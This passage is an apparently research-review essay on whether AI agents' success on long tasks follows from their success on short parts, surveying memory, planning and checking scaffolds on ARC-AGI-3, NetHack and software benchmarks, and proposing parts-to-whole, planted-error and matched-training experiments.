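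OpenAI had given this explanation two months earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so part of the gap may come from testing Sol in unfamiliar conditions. OpenAI sells the interface that provides these settings.

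The Standard harness tests one skill included in the separate-skill hypothesis, because the model must decide what to write down. Astra's notes were precise and compact, with its own shorthand for objects, rules and plans, but they were a poor substitute for its full reasoning. However, developers could supply what was missing by turning on two settings.

These games are also short when measured by the time people take, which is how time horizons are defined. People in ARC Prize's tests attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or one every ten minutes. The games are long only in the text and actions they require of the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that the number of steps in a task, the size of the context window and the presence of lasting memory can vary independently. Astra's result therefore shows that poor memory can hold an agent back on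 a ten-minute task, but not that a month-long project needs a memory skill that short tasks can't test. The rules of each game are also fixed, whereas notes on a real project can go out of date when a client changes the requirements.

### Full logs and self-written notes

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the memory available to a coding agent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. With GPT-5.5, an agent that could keep its own notes scored 24.0%. Adding a complete log of every move and board raised the score to 41.2%. Deleting the agent's own files after every call lowered the score by about four points without the log and half a point with it.

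The log was useful only when agents had the right tools. An agent that could read the log but not search it scored 23.1%. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%. An agent with code but no log scored 24.0%. Agents used code to replay old moves, test their theories of the rules and search for routes, so the log helped them check their work as well as remember it.

Fox and colleagues come close to reporting how the log's effect varies with task length. Agents with and without the log both did well on two of the shortest games that agents consistently completed, where a typical successful run took about 160 to 270 actions. On a longer maze game, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without it averaged 34.2%. This would be expected if the log supplies a missing long-task skill, but the games differed in more than length. In the short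 games, the current board reveals most of the rules, so an agent has less to remember.

A similar pattern appeared in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends an episode. GPT-5.6 played the same dungeon for five episodes in a row. With the log, it did only modestly better in the first episode, but after five its average best score was 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. The benefit here came from learning across attempts rather than from managing one longer attempt.

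Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger effect for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% on the official harness to 99.95% with a log and code tools. That is a vendor's own result, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the log and how much from the tools.

### Removing memory, plans and checks separately

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested models with perfect versions of three aids: the next step of an optimal plan, an accurate description of the current state, and a shortened history without distractions. The tasks were simple games of adjustable size, such as crossing a grid with holes or searching a tree for a value. Planning help consistently improved success, while the value of the other two depended on the game and the model.

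This result is weaker evidence that planning is the missing skill than it looks, because the supplied plan named a one-turn subtask at every turn, and completing that subtask was always an optimal move. Such help directly raises step accuracy, so a gain would also be expected if long-task competence emerges from accuracy on single steps. The models (mostly Qwen3, without extended thinking) usually chose good individual moves but often failed the whole game, which Rakhsha and colleagues attribute to compounding errors.

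A looser plan can also help. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026), a blueprint of the task's stages raised success on ALFWorld's household chores to 92% and cut the average run from 21.6 steps to 16.4. Adding written rules to a verifier reduced invalid actions further but lowered overall success. In *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026), pass rates rose and then fell as the scaffold split tasks into more subgoals, and the best number of subgoals differed between agents.

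Agents often score lower without memory. In *HyMem* (2026), an agent without its memory management scored 9 percentage points lower on web research questions and 18.6 points lower on GAIA's general-assistant questions. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which long-term memory raised scores by 5.6 points and better tools raised them by 3.3, while a new system prompt lowered them by 2.3. Neither result is broken down by task length. In *EdgeBench* (2026), whose tasks run for 12 hours, agents often did better when restarted with a progress file than in one continuous session, but not for every task or model.

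The contents of an agent's memory matter more than having a place to store them. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) gave four models a memory system that held no learned lessons and found no measurable gain on customer-service tasks. Only one of the models improved measurably, and its gain came from the lessons the system later stored.

The closest match to the separate-skill prediction comes from a scaffold that combines all three kinds of aid. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a manager keeps a record of the task and chooses the next subtask, an executor carries it out in a fresh context, and an auditor inspects the result. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, success rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, which mixes screen and command-line work, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Gains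 tended to be largest on tasks with many dependent changes to track, while success rose less or fell on several kinds of short analytical task.

In one comparison, the model without the new scaffold noticed that a dialog box in a network-analysis program had stopped responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the scaffold, the manager recorded the failure and sent later executors to collect the missing evidence instead. The same model played all three roles, so it could already plan and check well enough once the scaffold made it plan and check separately. More computation can't explain every gain, because the scaffold used 24% fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench. But Ma and colleagues' main comparisons don't remove the record, the fresh contexts and the audits one at a time, so they can't show which of them improved the results.

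An analysis of 95 failed runs suggests that independent checks could often find evidence of an error before a run fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude look in each run for the first fault that led to its failure. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. They illustrate the problem with a separate run from a simulated software company, in which an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer.

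Nobody reran the 95 failed tasks with a checker, so it is only a prediction that one would have worked. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A check would help in those runs only if the agent could then come up with a better plan. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' research projects failed to do this even after a critic had pointed out many of their mistakes.

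## Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test of the two hypotheses compares an agent's success on a whole task with its success on the parts. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to run this test. It also audits nine existing studies of long tasks and finds that none carried out the full procedure.

### The parts-to-whole comparison

The experimenter divides a long task into parts, each with its own check, and fixes the division, starting states and budgets before any runs. The agent attempts each part from a state in which all earlier parts are correct. Multiplying its success rates on the parts gives the predicted success rate for the whole task. The same agent then attempts the whole task from the beginning with the same scaffold.

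With eight parts at 90% each, the prediction is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. Suppose the agent completes only 30% of the whole tasks. Peng and colleagues express such a shortfall as a logarithm, which they call the horizon residual:

$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{predicted}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

The residual here is ln(0.43/0.30), or 0.36. A residual of zero means success on the parts accounts for success on the whole, and a negative residual means the agent did better than predicted.

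The emergent-competence hypothesis predicts a residual of zero or a little below at every task length. The separate-skill hypothesis predicts a positive residual that grows with length and is largest where the parts depend on each other. To test the effect of dependence, Peng and colleagues suggest comparing tasks whose parts are equally hard but differently connected, such as four unrelated bug fixes and a migration in which the new database schema constrains the storage code, which constrains the programming interface and then the client program. An agent that is bad at managing dependencies should fall short only on the migration.

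The parts must come from the long tasks themselves. If Hilton's hardest-subtask model is right, a typical one-hour task is easier than the hardest hour of an eight-hour task, so using unrelated one-hour tasks to predict success on the eight-hour task would give too high an estimate, even for an agent that has every skill it needs.

The main confound is that a clean start changes more than the code. It also gives the agent an empty context, its own budget and a statement of the current goal, which may tell it where to look. Peng and colleagues recommend matching budgets, recording exactly what each starting state reveals, and repeating the analysis with several reasonable cuts. They would draw a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign under every cut.

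Grading errors can also hide a shortfall. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct parts, the measured rate per part falls from 90% to about 88%, and the predicted rate for the whole task falls from 43% to 37%. A single check at the end with the same error rate lowers the measured rate for the whole task by less than one point.

### How many tasks the comparison needs

For an ordinary comparison of two groups, the number of independent tasks needed in each is about

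$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the predicted success rate and *p*<sub>2</sub> is the actual one. The two constants give a 5% two-sided test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 43% from 30% takes about 210 tasks per group.

| Actual success on the whole task (43% predicted) | Tasks needed per group |
|---|---|
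| 35% | 570 |
| 30% | 210 |
| 20% | 60 |
| 10% | 24 |

METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, enough to detect only a very large shortfall. Running each task seven times would give 217 results, but they would not be independent, because agents often pass or fail the same task every time. Testing agents on both the whole tasks and the parts of those same tasks should somewhat reduce the number of tasks needed, since a task that is easy in pieces is usually easier as a whole.

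Expert labour would probably cost more than computing. In *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through 98 development milestones in real codebases, and a full evaluation with Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $500, or about $5 per milestone. If each part of a task cost the same, running 210 eight-part tasks both whole and in parts would cost about $17,000 per agent. But an expert would need 1,680 hours to work through 210 eight-hour tasks once, and someone would also have to write a check and a correct starting state for every part. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) could save some of this labour, because its long tasks are already divided into separately graded subtasks.

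### Repairs and missing parts

The simple product is accurate only if failed parts stay failed. In a real project, an agent may get part three wrong and fix it during part six. If later work repairs half of all failed parts, the effective success rate per part is 95%, and the predicted success rate for eight parts is 66%. An agent that completed 43% of the whole tasks would then match the simple product but fall 23 points short of the prediction that accounts for repairs.

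Experimenters therefore need to measure an agent's ability to repair earlier mistakes separately. For example, they can start the agent on part six of a task with an error already in part three, not mention the error, and record how often the agent fixes it. By repeating this with different errors, they can estimate how likely the agent is to fix each one, then combine these probabilities in a simulation to predict how it will do on the whole task.

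Cutting a task into parts can also leave out work that the whole task requires. In the eight-part example, the experimenter chose the parts, but an agent given only the goal has to choose them itself. Suppose it divides the work sensibly 70% of the time and otherwise fails. The corrected prediction is then 0.7 × 43%, or 30%, and the apparent shortfall disappears. The experimenter could measure how well the agent divides the work by asking it for a plan and having other agents carry it out, or by running the whole task both with the division supplied and with only the goal.

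The correction doesn't automatically favour emergent competence. If agents plan eight-hour projects much worse than ten-minute planning exercises suggest, the corrected prediction matches the result only because it now includes the missing skill.

Dividing a long task into parts can also easily leave out the work of joining the parts together, keeping earlier parts working and deciding when the job is finished. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate but became worse at preserving what already worked. Tests that check only each part's new feature would miss this decline.

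### What chains of software tasks already show

The closest existing data come from Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*. They assembled 100 chains of related bugs from Python projects, almost all with three bugs each, and tested seven models with three ways of managing context. In one condition, the agent started each bug from code that included the original developers' fixes for the earlier ones. In another, it continued from its own code.

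| | Correct starting code | The agent's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per bug | 58.9% | 36.5% |
| Chains with every bug fixed | 20.0% | 17.0% |

The second row compares the parts with the whole, and it shows a shortfall of only three points. The first row looks like a severe failure at long tasks because it also reflects bugs the agent fails after it has already lost the chain. Those later failures lower the average per bug but don't change the count of complete chains. The prediction for the whole depends only on how well the agent does on each bug after fixing all the earlier ones.

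A three-point difference is within the noise for any one model with 100 chains. But the rate fell in 17 of the 21 combinations of model and context setting, so there may be a small real effect, which could matter more on longer chains. Two handovers from one bug to the next reduced success to 85% of the predicted rate, or by about 8% per handover. If each of seven handovers reduced success by the same proportion, a predicted rate of 43% would become 24%.

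The chains also show why predictions must be calculated within each task before averaging. Starting from correct code, GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs. Multiplying these averages gives 33%, but it fixed every bug in only 24% of chains from correct code and 23% on its own code. Using the multiplied averages would therefore give a shortfall of ten points instead of one. The gap between 33% and 24% may arise because Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model could fix more than half the bugs, which would tend to spread the hard bugs out, one to a chain.

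They also report that 318 of 663 failures on later bugs were "chain errors", meaning that the same system fixed the bug when it started from correct code. The share of failures caused by the agent's earlier work is probably lower, because an agent that fixes a bug 60% of the time will sometimes succeed from correct code and fail from its own code by chance.

Deng and colleagues found a much larger gap, with scores above 80% on separate milestones and at most 38% in continuous work. But these scores give credit for partial success, so multiplying them doesn't give the chance of completing the whole task. They also include milestones attempted after earlier ones had failed, which is the same problem that made the fall per bug in *ChainSWE* misleading.

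*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports results for current models on 69 software projects of 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours of agent time allowed per step. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of steps and completed 18.5% of projects. If its steps succeeded independently at the average rate, it would complete about 1% of eight-step projects. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Either a failed step ruins the next one, or some projects are easy throughout and others hard throughout. Running each step from correct starting code would separate these explanations, and the paper lists that test as future work.

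### Supplying the plan

A shortfall would show that something is missing, but not what. Peng and colleagues mention a benchmark in which agents passed 8.9% of the runs where they didn't condense their context partway through, and none of the 71 runs where they did. Condensing may have caused the failures, or agents may have condensed mostly in runs that were already going badly. To find the cause, researchers have to assign treatments to runs at random.

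To test planning, the experimenter gives the agent an expert's plan in half the runs. The plan lists the parts of the task, their order and roughly how much time to spend on each, but not how to do them. All runs have the same tools, tests and budgets, and the tasks range from under an hour to several days. The separate-skill hypothesis predicts that the plan will raise success from 30% to about 43% in the eight-part example and have little effect on short tasks. If success in that example stays near 30%, poor planning was not causing the failures.

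The main confound is that a plan can make the parts easier. Raising the success rate per part from 90% to 92% would raise the predicted success rate for the whole task from 43% to 51%, even without any help with planning. The experimenter should therefore test the parts separately, with and without the plan in view. A third group could work from a plan the same model wrote in a separate session, which would show whether the model can already plan.

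This design can reuse the tasks and parts from the first comparison, so the only extra work is writing the plans and doing the runs. Experts would need 210 to 420 hours to write 210 plans, at one to two hours per plan, which is about what Greenblatt spent on guidance for his large projects. Showing that a plan helps more on long tasks than on short ones takes more data than showing that it helps at all, because there are four groups instead of two and each needs about twice as many tasks to detect a difference of the same size.

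### Planting an error

To test whether error recovery gets worse over a long project, an experimenter can plant the same mistake at different distances from its first visible symptom. For example, the experimenter might label weekly figures as daily ones in a sales analysis. The totals first fail to match after ten minutes of task length in one version, and after one, four or sixteen hours in the others. The symptom is equally obvious in every version. The experimenter records whether the agent finds the evidence, recognises that there is a mistake, and repairs it. The experimenter also does matching runs without the planted error, to measure how often agents fail anyway or "repair" things that were right.

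Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment is a partial precedent. They planted wrong answers in a model's history and measured whether these led to new errors, but not whether the model went back and corrected the planted answers.

Emergent competence predicts that recovery will depend on how clear the symptom is and how much work the repair takes, both of which short tests can measure. The separate-skill hypothesis predicts that recovery will also decline with distance. Even a modest decline would matter, because a drop in the repair rate from 90% to 80% doubles the number of unrepaired mistakes.

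An older mistake takes more work to repair, whatever the agent's skill, because more has been built on it. To control for this confound, researchers can give a fresh agent the same files at the moment the symptom appears, without the earlier history. If the fresh agent also fails, the difficulty lies in the files. If it succeeds where the original agent fails, something about doing the earlier work hurt the original agent's performance, such as a crowded context or attachment to an early conclusion.

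Experimenters should record each stage separately because agents can see a symptom and dismiss it. Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. The agent accepted the result because it matched code from the previous release, and stopped with more than three hours left. Experimenters should also plant omissions, not just wrong edits. Among the chain errors that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, the earlier fix had done too little about nine times as often as it had done too much.

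This is one of the cheaper designs because detecting a drop in the recovery rate from 60% to 30% takes only about 40 planted errors at each distance, and the experimenter can save a project's state and start many runs from it. Errors taken from agents' own failed runs would be more realistic than invented ones, which might stand out from the surrounding work.

### Training matched models on different lengths

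Training experiments can show whether a model can learn a missing skill only by practising on long tasks. Researchers randomly assign identical copies of a model to practise on short tasks, long tasks or a mix, using the same total amount of computation for each copy. They then test every copy on whole tasks and on separate parts, all taken from projects that none of the copies has seen.

Suppose the copies trained on short tasks and those trained on long ones all reach 90% per part. If both groups complete about 43% of whole tasks, the second group learned nothing extra from training on long tasks. If the copies trained on short tasks complete 30% and the others 43%, the second group learned something that the separate parts don't measure. Comparing only whole-task scores would be less informative, because training on long tasks can also make the copies more reliable at the individual parts.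 The existing transfer experiments with chained maths problems and string functions use a version of this design, but their longest problems take a person minutes, not days.

Giving the short-task and long-task copies equal computing power creates the main confound. If the computing power needed rises in proportion to task length, one eight-hour task uses as much as 48 ten-minute tasks, so the model trained on long tasks sees far fewer situations and gets fewer rewards to learn from. Researchers can keep the subject matter equal by training the short-task copies on separate parts of the projects that the long-task copies do whole. They can also lengthen the tasks in stages, as Motwani and colleagues did with maths problems.

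This is the most expensive design. Training results vary with random starting conditions, so each group needs more than one separately trained copy, even if each copy is tested on thousands of tasks. Three copies in each of three groups would take nine training runs. A small open model would make these runs affordable but might be unable to do any eight-hour task, so an AI company would probably have to run the decisive version.

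### Looking for a second ability across models

Researchers could give many models a large set of short tasks and two unrelated sets of long ones, perhaps software projects and historical research, then predict each model's long-task scores from its short-task results. If long tasks need a skill of their own, a model that does better than predicted on the software projects should also do better than predicted on the historical research. If long-task competence instead emerges from short-task skills, the prediction errors for the two sets should be unrelated.

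In a statistical model, let θ be a model's general ability and φ its ability at long tasks:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,\theta + c\,\varphi - b$$

Here *b* is a task's difficulty, and *a* and *c* measure how strongly success on it depends on each ability. Emergent competence implies that *c* is near zero even for long tasks.

Short tests that are too easy would make long tasks appear to need a second ability even if they don't. Small differences in accuracy per step compound into large differences on long tasks, so researchers should base their predictions on error rates and include hard short tasks. Hilton's hardest-subtask model is another reason to include them. AI models from one developer may also share strengths because they share training data. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) fitted METR's data with a model in which each task is a sequence of steps. This model reproduced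 correlations between AI models that METR's analysis had missed, but it did not explain other patterns among tasks.

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of prediction errors requires about 29 independent models. More models than that exist, but many are too closely related to count as independent. The runs require no new training, so most of the cost is in building enough long tasks in a second field.

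Two studies come near this design. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (NeurIPS 2025 workshop), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues proposed that persistence, dexterity and adaptability are precursors to success on long tasks. They built simple computer-generated tests of these abilities and compared models' scores with their results on SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real software issues. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test of only about ten steps correlated strongly with many tests of hundreds of steps.

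These correlations don't show that adaptability itself matters for long tasks, because better models tend to score higher on everything. SWE-bench also tests single fixes rather than long projects, and Brown and colleagues say their predictions were correct but had large error bars. If short tests like these did predict success on week-long projects, that would support emergent competence, because an ability that a ten-step test can measure doesn't lag behind short-task ability.

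*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used models' results to infer how long tasks take people. It applied item response theory to pass-or-fail results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, giving each model a single ability score. Estimated difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time and accounted for 81% of its variation on METR's tasks. People took about 2.26 times as long for each additional unit of difficulty. On Cybench, a set of security contests, 92% of the inferred times were within a factor of two of the real ones. The horizon of the best models doubled about every six months.

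Liu and colleagues' single scale from seconds to hours fits emergent competence, but they assigned each model only one ability score, so their method could not have found a second ability. The link between difficulty and human time doesn't rule out a second ability, because a missing long-task skill would also make long tasks harder for models. They also excluded the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, since the method can't estimate their difficulty reliably. If agents lack a skill entirely, the tasks that need it would be among those excluded. Reanalyzing the same data with a second ability and testing whether it improves predictions of held-out results would take very little work, though few of the tasks are long enough to reveal much.

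### Predictions to make before the next models arrive

A forecast published before a new model's release is harder to explain away than an analysis done afterwards. Such a forecast needs tasks whose length is known before any model can do them. *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, a post on LessWrong, notes that human completion time can be measured that early. *BRIDGE*, by contrast, needs models' results to place a task on its scale.

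Suppose today's agent succeeds at each of a task's eight parts 90% of the time and has little chance to fix earlier mistakes later on. It completes the whole task 30% of the time, although its success on the parts predicts about 43%. When the next model comes out, researchers test it on the parts first and find that it succeeds at each 95% of the time. If success on the whole now depends only on success on the parts, the new model should complete about 66% of the tasks. If it still lacks a separate skill, and this reduces its successes by the same proportion as before, it should complete about 46%. If the success rates on the parts are known precisely, about 45 tasks are enough to tell these forecasts apart. A result near 46% would favour separate skills. A result near 66% would mean that the missing ability had improved at least as fast as performance on the parts.

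The other designs allow similar forecasts. Researchers could use how well a new model recovers from errors planted ten minutes earlier to predict how well it will recover from errors planted four hours earlier. They could also test it on long software projects first and, if it does better than its short-task results suggest, predict that it will do the same on long historical research. Emergent competence predicts no such carry-over.

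Researchers could run one test with existing materials. *Multi-step SWE* has a reference solution for each of its 574 steps, so a new model could start every step from correct code. Multiplying its success rates on the steps of each project would give the completion rate to expect if long tasks need no skills of their own. Agents took a median of 45 minutes on steps after the first, so one attempt at every step would take very roughly 430 hours of running time, and reliable rates would need several attempts. Assuming the new model completes about as many of the 69 projects as Opus 5.5 did, the test could detect a shortfall from the expected rate if that rate were about 40% or more. If it were 20%, the difficulty of the individual steps would be enough to explain most of the failures.
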